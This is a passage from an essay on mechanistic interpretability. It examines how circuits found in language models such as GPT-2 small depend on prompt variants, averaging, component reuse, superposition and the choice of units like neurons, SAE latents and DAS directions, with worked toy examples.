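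Rai and colleagues replace only the last name, although they describe this as the contrast used by Wang and colleagues, who replace all three. GPT-2's heads can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so if two prompts are identical before the second "John", every internal value before that point is identical too. The previous token heads in the 2022 circuit act earlier, at "went", so replacing all three names can detect their contribution but replacing only the last can't.

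None of the three contrasts would find a component that recognises that "gave a drink to" calls for a person. A contrasting sentence that calls for something else could reveal such a component, but the logit difference would still miss it if the component favoured both names equally. The probability of "Mary", which Wang and colleagues also report, would reflect its effect. Accuracy is cruder than either measure, because removing a component can halve the logit difference without changing which word ranks highest. Some researchers instead use the KL divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution over next words changes, and so also picks up changes unrelated to names.

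### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

Rai and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts matters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists what is in each box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then begins a sentence about the contents of one box. If that box is D, the model should continue with "medicine". The variants differ in complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (the order of the names, or which box the question is about) or domain ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names).

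For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of the model's edges, or about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and 200 from another. The score is faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit gives the full model's logit difference and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that push against the right answer.

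| Model and task | Circuit found on | Tested on | Faithfulness | Score of the tested variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | Names | Letters | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| | Letters | Names | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small, names | "Mary and John" order | "John and Mary" order | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| | "John and Mary" order | "Mary and John" order | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | Two people | Three people | 0.57 | 0.98 |
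| | Three people | Two people | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, boxes | First of eight boxes | Eighth box | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| | Eighth box | First box | 1.22 | 0.80 |

(In all the name-order sentences John gives the drink. The main text of the paper gives the first-box circuit 0.93 on its own prompts, but the full table has 0.80.)

Rai and colleagues compared each circuit tested on another variant with that variant's own circuit, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. When letters replaced names, transfer failed in both directions in all three models.

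The one-way results are harder to interpret. The three-person circuit may contain everything the two-person circuit needs plus something extra for the third person, in which case the model has one mechanism and uses more of it on harder prompts. Or the model may have two mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven two-way failures are better evidence of different mechanisms, but those circuits still shared many edges. Their overlap (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either) ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.026. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so a large part of the difference between any two circuits is noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed in structure between common and rare words but worked equally well on both, so the failure to transfer suggests a different mechanism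 more strongly than the low overlap does.

### One prompt at a time

A researcher can avoid grouping prompts in advance by tracing a circuit for each one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that also needs no contrasting prompt. The method starts from the components that directly affect the right answer's logit. For each head among them, it takes the position the head attends to and finds a small set of earlier outputs whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote those outputs, back to the start of the network. Franco and colleagues call what passes along each connection a signal.

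They traced prompts from 15 templates in both name orders, keeping only prompts the model got right, and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two families, one for each name order, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. The circuits of Pythia-160M, another small model, fell into more families, which followed the wording instead. We couldn't have predicted from the task which kind of variation would matter to each model.

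Name mover 9.9 belongs to both of GPT-2's families but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the indirect object comes first, this signal can't identify it, and 9.9 uses vaguer cues about parallel structure. One language model wrote these descriptions and another judged them, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had descriptions that passed a test for fitting better than chance. But the difference between the families doesn't depend on the descriptions, because it appears in the signals themselves.

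The two name orders seem less distinct in the transfer results for GPT-2. The circuit found on "John and Mary" sentences scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit, but the other order's circuit failed on "John and Mary" sentences. The model probably uses many of the same components for both orders, even if head 9.9 finds the name differently in each.

### What averaging hides

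Most automated methods score every edge on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the edges with the highest averages. An edge that scores 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt. If the first edge is left out but is essential for that tenth, the circuit will fail on those prompts, and its overall performance will barely reflect the failure.

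Something like this happens with the two name orders in GPT-2 small. When Rai and colleagues pooled them, the resulting circuit had a respectable faithfulness of 0.73. But it scored 0.76 on "John and Mary" sentences and only 0.40 on "Mary and John" sentences, while a circuit found using only those sentences reached 0.59. A slower method that ablates each edge directly gave the same pattern (0.95 and 0.57). The two larger models did not have this weakness on either order.

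Averaging can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box questions in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. You couldn't tell from those two scores alone that each task's own circuit is nearly useless for the other task. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so it was mostly a combination of the two. This didn't happen in every mixture. With a cruder scoring method, the circuit for the same pair of tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

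Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups prompts with similar edge scores before averaging, then finds a circuit for each group. For all seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the grouping put the two variants mostly into different clusters, without using labels for which variant each prompt came from. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven cases, whereas splitting the prompts at random produced a boundary in two. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right, particularly since they had to set the number of groups within each task themselves.

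### Parts that serve many behaviours

Different behaviours can also share components. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo and colleagues compared indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium with a task called Colored Objects, in which the model names the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. The researchers took this as evidence that the model has general-purpose steps, such as ruling out some candidates and copying the one that remains, and applies them to both names and colours.

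Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether such overlap is special to related tasks. They studied six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. They took the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, even for tasks as different as addition and school science questions. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. They mainly ablated components by setting their activations to zero, but report that their conclusions held when they used average activations instead.

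This is the best evidence that many shared components support the model's processing in general rather than a particular task. If ablating the addition circuit harms performance on science questions as much as ablating the science circuit does, we learn little about how the model does either task from finding a component in both circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLPs, which Li and Subramani suggest do background work that every later computation needs. One of the three attention heads, head 10 in layer 4, looks more like a standing condition for addition than a step in it, because it directed 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt.

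A component can be part of one activity even if it is also part of another. The tongue is part of both speaking and swallowing, and nobody would leave it out of an account of speech for that reason. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn reusable operations and that the shared core may be worth studying for its own sake. The other two shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B attend to the words that matter for whatever task the model is doing. If one of them fetches a name in one task and a number in another, it performs a necessary step in both.

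A component can be part of a behaviour whether or not other behaviours also use it. A better test is whether the component carries a change in the input through to the output. A name mover passes this test for names, and would still pass if it also copied colours. The test doesn't show how specific the component's role is. Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model used many of the same components for indirect object identification in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but that the signals passing between them often depended on the language.

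There are also reasons to treat the overlap figures cautiously. Two tasks with the same answer format may share components that only produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this about its own comparison, where both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and warns against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting. Overlap also depends on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks.

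The result also changes with the size of the units. Li and Subramani found that circuits built from single MLP neurons were specific to a task but varied between prompts. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. For circuits built from heads and MLPs, that share was 89%, and the same components appeared in nearly every task.

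### Stating a claim that others can check

"Head 9.9 is part of indirect object identification" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, acting at the final word, contributes to the model's preference for the unrepeated name over the repeated one. We would measure this preference by the logit difference on active sentences with two people in either order, and compare them with sentences containing three unrelated names. Anyone can build those prompts and patch the head. If the logit difference doesn't change, the claim is false.

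The researcher should also report results for each name order, and preferably the spread across single prompts, since a good average is compatible with failure on half of the sentences. A claim about the head's function must include the signal the head is thought to use, because head 9.9 copies the right name in both orders while relying on different cues. If the claim is that the head is special to this behaviour, the researcher needs to name the other tasks and show that ablating the head does less damage there. None of this extends to prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" until someone has tested the head on them. The circuit for names recovered only 56% of the model's logit difference on those prompts.

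## How superposition and distributed representation blur the parts

Even if a claim about head 9.9 specifies the model, the prompts and the measure, it may still assume that the head is a sensible unit to study. Neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated features, and a single feature is often spread across many neurons or heads. Such a component may not be a natural part of any one behaviour, even if removing it changes several.

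### Three features in two neurons

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues provide a small example. These networks squeeze a list of features into fewer hidden values and then try to recover the list. For three equally important features that rarely occur together, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. If we call the two hidden values neurons, the features have these directions:

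$$w_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When one feature is active at strength 1, the neurons take the values in its direction. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the neurons' values with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. (The trained versions also add a constant, which we ignore here.) With only feature 2 active, its reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the other two come to −0.5 and are set to zero. So three features fit into two neurons as long as only one is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are only 0.5 each, and if all three are active, both neurons and all three readings are zero.

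Zeroing one neuron has these effects:

| Active feature | Its reading, network intact | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, and feature 3 falsely reads 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25, and feature 2 falsely reads 0.25 |

A researcher who zeroes neuron 1 while studying a behaviour that depends on feature 2 would see a drop of a quarter and might report the neuron as a minor part of the circuit. The researcher could not tell from the prompts for that behaviour that the neuron also carries all of feature 1.

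The false readings are more misleading. When feature 2 is active, neuron 1 pushes the reading for feature 3 up by 0.25 and neuron 2 pushes it down by 0.75. Without neuron 2, only the upward push remains. Someone studying a behaviour that feature 3 triggers would see the behaviour start to appear on prompts without feature 3, and might conclude that neuron 2 exists to suppress that behaviour. But this suppression is a by-product of two features sharing a neuron. Ablation disrupts whatever shares the neuron, but the researcher sees only the effects on the chosen behaviour.

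If the three features are equally common, both neurons average zero, so replacing a neuron with its average is the same as setting it to zero. The result of patching again depends on which run we copy from. If we copy neuron 2's value from a run with feature 3 active into a run with feature 2 active, the network reads feature 3 at full strength and feature 2 at zero, so neuron 2 seems to carry everything. If we copy it from a run with feature 1 active instead, the network again reads features 2 and 3 at 0.25 each.

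These hidden values are also "neurons" only in a loose sense. No activation function acts on them separately, so we could rotate all three directions by 45 degrees without changing any reading. After that rotation, zeroing the first value would remove half of feature 1, 93% of feature 2 and 7% of feature 3. The residual stream can be rotated in the same way, so its individual entries make poor candidates for parts. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the computation.

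Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with an activation function on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When each was active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. Whether a neuron represented one feature or several therefore depended on how often the features occurred in the training data.

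### Fifty small contributions

Superposition and distributed representation often occur together, but either can occur alone. One neuron can store two features, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. This is superposition without distribution, and zeroing the neuron destroys both features. Two neurons can store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but each neuron responds to both features, and zeroing either neuron halves the reading of each feature.

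Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a neuron responding to unrelated things is not proof of superposition. According to work summarised in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), random initialisation can also produce such neurons, even in a network with more neurons than features. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

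Distributed representation causes a separate problem when researchers select components by the size of their effects. Suppose fifty components each supply 2% of an effect. A 5% threshold selects none of them, although together they supply all of it. The result is more misleading if one component supplies 10% and forty-five supply 2% each, because the same threshold then returns a simple circuit of one component that accounts for only a tenth of the effect. Lowering the threshold to 1% brings in all the small contributors, along with any component whose measured effect exceeds 1% by chance.

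Using bigger units doesn't necessarily avoid this. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. They cite evidence that a representation can spread across attention heads and even across layers.

### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store features and read them back, whereas a circuit is supposed to compute something. A network computes in superposition when it computes more functions than it has neurons. The best-studied case is logical AND, where a layer takes a list of features that are each on (1) or off (0) and has to indicate for every pair whether both are on.

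One neuron can detect when both features in a pair are on by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is 1 only in that case. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, so this design needs that many neurons. Each neuron responds to only one pair, which makes it easy to say what it is part of.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a design that needs far fewer neurons if only a few features are on at once. Each neuron sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires whenever at least two of them are on. A later layer computes whether features A and B are both on by averaging all the neurons whose subsets include both.

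Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 5% chance of reading any given feature. About 25 neurons will then read both A and B, and about one of those will also read some third feature C. On average, the reading for "A and B" comes out like this:

| Features that are on | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.05 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.0025 |

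Averaging keeps the interference small because few of the 25 neurons also read C. Sparsity matters just as much, because if A and twenty other features were on but B was off, the false reading would average 1, the same as a true one.

These are averages, and some of the half-million pairs would have larger errors. To keep every pair within a fixed error, Hänni and colleagues use larger groups and prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. But we can infer little from this result about layers of realistic size, because Shi and colleagues put that logarithmic factor alone at about 25 billion for a million features.

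If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer works from approximate values, and the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Errors build up when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with error-correction layers that reduce the errors before the next computation. The required width then grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of features. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument for this deep version is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

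In the example with 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads about 50 features and so helps to compute about 1,250 different ANDs. A behaviour that depends on "A and B" uses 25 of these neurons, and each supplies 4% of the reading, so a 5% threshold would select none of them. If an error-correction layer follows, ablating one neuron might have no effect, because the layer could restore a reading of 0.96 to nearly 1. Ablating all 25 would remove "A and B" but lower the readings for most of the other affected pairs by only about 4%. The group is therefore much easier to assign to a behaviour than any single neuron in it.

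Real models may contain something like error correction. As weak evidence for this, Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations barely affected the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer evidence from large language models that the correction is specific to particular features.

There is also a limit to how much a layer can compute this way. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider an architecture that can compute any chosen list of ANDs, depending on its parameters. The parameters then have to distinguish one list from another, and there are so many possible lists that $k$ functions require on the order of $k \log k$ bits. Since $n$ neurons have about $n^2$ connections, they can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ functions. Storage is much cheaper,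 since the number of features a layer can merely represent may grow exponentially with its neurons. (The design of Hänni and colleagues always computes the same full set of pairs, so this limit doesn't apply to it.)

For 1,000 neurons, $n^2/\log n$ is about 100,000, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. A layer near that limit would have to use each neuron for at least a hundred functions on average. Adler and Shavit also give a design that nearly reaches the limit without errors. In one part of the design, the network sends each input to overlapping groups of neurons, or channels, each dedicated to a particular output. They report that later work found the same pattern in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

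Hänni and colleagues prove that you can read off the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Nobody trained that layer to compute anything, and later layers need not use the result. Finding that some neurons encode "A and B" therefore doesn't show that they contribute to any behaviour.

### Does training produce shared computation?

The designs of Hänni and colleagues show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example of a trained network that shares neurons among features. Its 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so without sharing the network could handle only 20 features. As the features became sparser, more of the neurons served several features, though the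 most important features tended to keep neurons of their own.

In one version, some neurons seemed to exist only because others were shared between features. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature $a$ and −½ for feature $b$, with output weights of ½ and 2. When $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the neuron outputs 2, which gives the right answer for $a$ but a false 4 for $b$. A second neuron then pushes the output for $b$ below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to zero. Ablating this second neuron would damage the answer for $b$, so by causal contribution it is part of computing $b$, even though it would be unnecessary if the two features didn't share a neuron.

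A later network that appeared to compute in superposition probably does not. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained the network, which has 50 neurons, to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The evidence for superposition was that it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a quirk of the architecture that mixed other inputs into each target answer. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

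Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the source of the mixing and changed how training penalises errors. Under the usual squared error, the network again computed only half the features. Under the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors far more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

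They tested whether these groups of neurons identify the features. For each pair of features with groups of the same size, they placed the activations that one feature produced on the other feature's neurons. The network's top output was the second feature every time. The group therefore determines which feature the network outputs, and no single neuron could do so, because each belongs to about eleven groups.

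The choice of groups seems largely arbitrary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a copy of the network using only the original's groups and three numbers, and the copy's error was 1.13 times the original's. For a copy with artificial groups of five neurons, chosen to overlap as little as possible, the ratio was 1.12. So a list of the neurons that serve feature 37 would be accurate for this network, but a different list would have worked about as well.

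This is strong evidence that training can produce shared computation, at least in one layer with artificial data. The outcome is also sensitive to the loss, since the same 50 neurons each had one job under one loss and about eleven under another. Neither experiment measured how many jobs a neuron has in a language model.

### Heads and neurons in language models

Researchers have labelled many attention heads with a single function, such as "name mover" or "number comparison". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) notes that researchers found these functions "in pre-defined contexts". If they test a head only on sentences about Mary and John, they can learn at most what it does with names.

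*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a broader survey of GPT-2 small, using learned features to describe what each of the 144 attention heads writes. The researchers looked at the ten features most strongly associated with each head and found that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

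That figure is probably a rough upper estimate, because it counts every head that didn't look single-purpose, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed heads whose features share a more abstract pattern. To check head 10.2 without using learned features, they built a dataset for each of its two apparent tasks and ablated each head in layer 10. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both. This confirms that the head matters for both tasks, though a head that matters for most text would give the same result.

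The heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for both names and colours may still have only one function, copying. A head whose operation changes is a harder case. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts. Ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions, which shows that the head is important but not what it was doing on a particular prompt.

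The evidence for single-purpose neurons is older and comes largely from image models, where the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the standard example. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which changing neurons that respond to recognisable concepts changed the network's behaviour as expected. For language models, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes experiments from 2023 in which early layers represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had neurons dedicated to high-level features. Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of single neurons were specific to a task also supports the idea of single-purpose neurons, although those neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

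Neurons can look more specialised than they are, because researchers often judge them by the inputs that activate them most. In the absolute-value network, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all their strongest activations came from the feature with the large weight, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which random directions produced coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as trained neurons did, so top examples alone are weak evidence that a neuron has one job.

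Even a neuron that responds to only one thing may matter little to how the network handles it. Hu and colleagues cite work on image networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. They also describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex from which researchers could still decode what the task required after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it.

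Narrow tasks may yield clean circuits. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with the features in each set always occurring together. The network arranged the features within each set nearly at right angles, so the overlap was mostly between sets. If language models do the same, the features involved in one type of sentence may hardly interfere with one another. A circuit found on those sentences could look clean even though its components have other functions on other inputs.

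### Degrees, groups and directions

Perhaps the simplest response is to let components belong to a behaviour **by degree**. In the three-feature network, neuron 1 supplies 100% of feature 1 and 25% of each of the others. Elhage and colleagues use a related measure, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is feature $i$'s direction scaled to length 1. Each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available.

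Degrees avoid an arbitrary threshold, and they describe the fifty components with 2% each quite well. They are less useful for the 10,000-neuron layer, where every neuron would belong to about 1,250 functions at 4% each. Some degrees would also have to be negative, as when neuron 2 lowers the reading for feature 3. The 45-degree rotation changed every share but left the network's output the same, so degrees mean something only where the neurons are meaningful units.

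We could instead count only groups of components as parts. This fits the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, where swapping groups changed the reported feature. But the groups are hard to find, since 50 neurons contain more than two million groups of five. Removing a group can also disrupt many other features. A feature's five or six neurons each serve about ten other features, so removing them would take at least one neuron from roughly half of the other 99.

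The most popular response is to change the units of analysis, usually by treating feature directions as the components. Attention heads can be split in the same way. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) breaks each head into several channels, each with its own directions for matching and moving information, and interprets them separately. Earlier methods might have labelled one head a "Halloween head", but other channels in that head had to do with position.

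Choosing the right directions doesn't remove the interference between them. Suppose only feature 1 is active in the triangle, and we ablate feature 2 by removing everything along its direction. Because the two directions overlap, feature 1 drops from 1 to 0.75. We avoid this if we read feature 2 as the network does, with negative results set to zero, and subtract only that amount. The amount here is zero, so feature 1 stays at 1. We therefore need to know how the network reads its features as well as where it stores them, and in a real model we usually have to estimate both.

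Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. If a neuron appears to carry a feature, researchers can remove the neuron and check whether the feature is still readable from the rest of the layer. If a population appears to carry the feature, they can check whether a few of its neurons are enough to read it. For head 9.9, this would mean testing whether one direction in its output accounts for the preference for "Mary", and whether the rest of the output matters for these sentences.

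## Choosing the units that can count as parts

A circuit can contain only the kinds of unit the researcher chose to look for. If the units are attention heads, the circuit must include all of head 9.9 or none of it, even if a single direction in the head's output produces the whole preference for "Mary". Researchers have mostly tried five kinds of unit.

| Unit | What can count as a part | What stays unexplained | Sign of a poor choice |
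|---|---|---|---|
| Head or whole MLP | A block of the architecture | Which of the block's jobs matters here | The same blocks turn up for every task |
| MLP neuron | One number inside an MLP | How hundreds of neurons work together | The list changes from prompt to prompt |
| Learned feature | A direction from a dictionary that a second network learns | Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct | A bigger dictionary always yields more parts |
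| Direction found by search | One direction, chosen for its effect on the behaviour | What normally sets the value along it | Patching the direction works but patching the whole component doesn't |
| Piece of the weights | A simple operation that reads one direction and writes another | How the pieces combine inside an activation function | Removing "unused" pieces changes the output |

### Heads, layers and neurons

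Heads and whole MLP layers are convenient units because there are few of them. Li and Subramani count 234 heads and MLPs in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 239,616 MLP neurons. But the same heads and MLPs kept appearing in their circuits for unrelated tasks, and we learn little by adding such a component to a circuit.

Neurons are much smaller, but most researchers had given up on them because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons had measured neurons in the wrong place. An MLP expands its input into a wider vector, applies an activation function to each entry, and multiplies by a matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. The earlier comparisons used the entries of the final output, whose axes are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream. In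 Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the entries just after the activation function were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output entries.

The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents", including harder sentences with another noun in the way ("The secretaries near the cars"). With an improved method for scoring neurons, about 200 of them were enough. When Arora and colleagues replaced all the other neurons with their averages, the model's preference for the right verb survived almost intact, and when they replaced these 200 instead, it almost disappeared. Circuits of learned features needed to be about as large. (The count treats one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two.)

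This is good evidence that neurons are a better unit than their reputation suggests, at least for one grammatical distinction tested on four sentence templates. The circuit is much less compact if we count connections. Starting from the thousand highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. We can use a list of 200 neurons to decide where to look, but nobody could tell by looking at 100,000 edges how the model matches a verb to its subject.

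### Learned features and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite one of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature. To use latents as the units of a circuit, Li and Subramani insert the SAE into the running model and split each activation $x$ in two:

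$$x = \text{decode}(a) + e$$

Here $a$ lists how active each latent is (mostly zeros), and $e$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The two terms add up exactly to the original activation, so the model behaves as before until someone changes a latent. Ablating a latent subtracts a multiple of that latent's direction from an activation of the original network. In that sense an SAE latent is a piece of the original network, although the SAE's training determined the boundaries of that piece.

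The error is also part of the network, and nobody knows what it contains. Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting it as a node whenever its score was high enough, so a "circuit of features" can include a node with no interpretation. The error can also be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million latents. When this SAE replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute.

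A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output using its own, wider layer of sparsely active units, or latents, so it replaces the neurons instead of describing their activity. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single latent can write to several layers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build a replacement model and drew attribution graphs from it. The nodes in these graphs are latents, and each edge shows how much one latent contributed to another on a single prompt. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this method produced circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but point out that it doesn't fully explain where attention heads attend and gives clean circuits only one prompt at a time.

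It is harder to say whether a latent in such a graph is part of the original network than it is for an SAE latent. The latent takes the place of the MLP's own neurons, which may compute the output through different intermediate steps. Suppose that an MLP handles all fifty American states with one general operation, while the transcoder has a separate latent for each state. A researcher could subtract the Texas latent's contribution from the real MLP's output, see the answer change, and conclude that the MLP has a Texas part, even though no step in the MLP deals with Texas alone.

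Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A transcoder has more units than the layer it replaces, often with a different activation function, so it can carry out computations that the original layer couldn't. They also trained transcoders on the same small language model with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Since the model was the same, most of the extra latents can't be extra parts of it. When they looked more closely at the latents' directions, they confirmed that the larger dictionaries were mostly splitting broad latents into narrower ones.

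Attribution graphs can still give correct results, and Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that one did. The Anthropic researchers had studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found latents for an intermediate step, Texas, between "Dallas" and "Austin". Arora and colleagues traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of latents. They found 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into the same six groups that the Anthropic researchers had reported, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

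The 23 neurons were picked by hand while replicating a known result, so the matching groups are weaker evidence than the interventions. One group, "state", didn't change the top answer. Still, two different units in two different models point to the same intermediate step. I am therefore fairly confident that such models pass through something like "Texas", but much less confident that any particular latent is the part that carries out that step.

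### Directions found by search

A researcher who already has a variable in mind doesn't need a whole dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a single direction, or a few, that carry that variable. It uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as the researcher predicted. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and we patch from run $A$ into run $B$, the new activation is

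$$\text{act}_B + (v \cdot \text{act}_A - v \cdot \text{act}_B)\, v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from run $B$.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even though the network doesn't use it. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It first computes three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and then outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal travels through $h_3$. Nothing reads $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, although it would affect the output if it weren't. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5:

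| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| An equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

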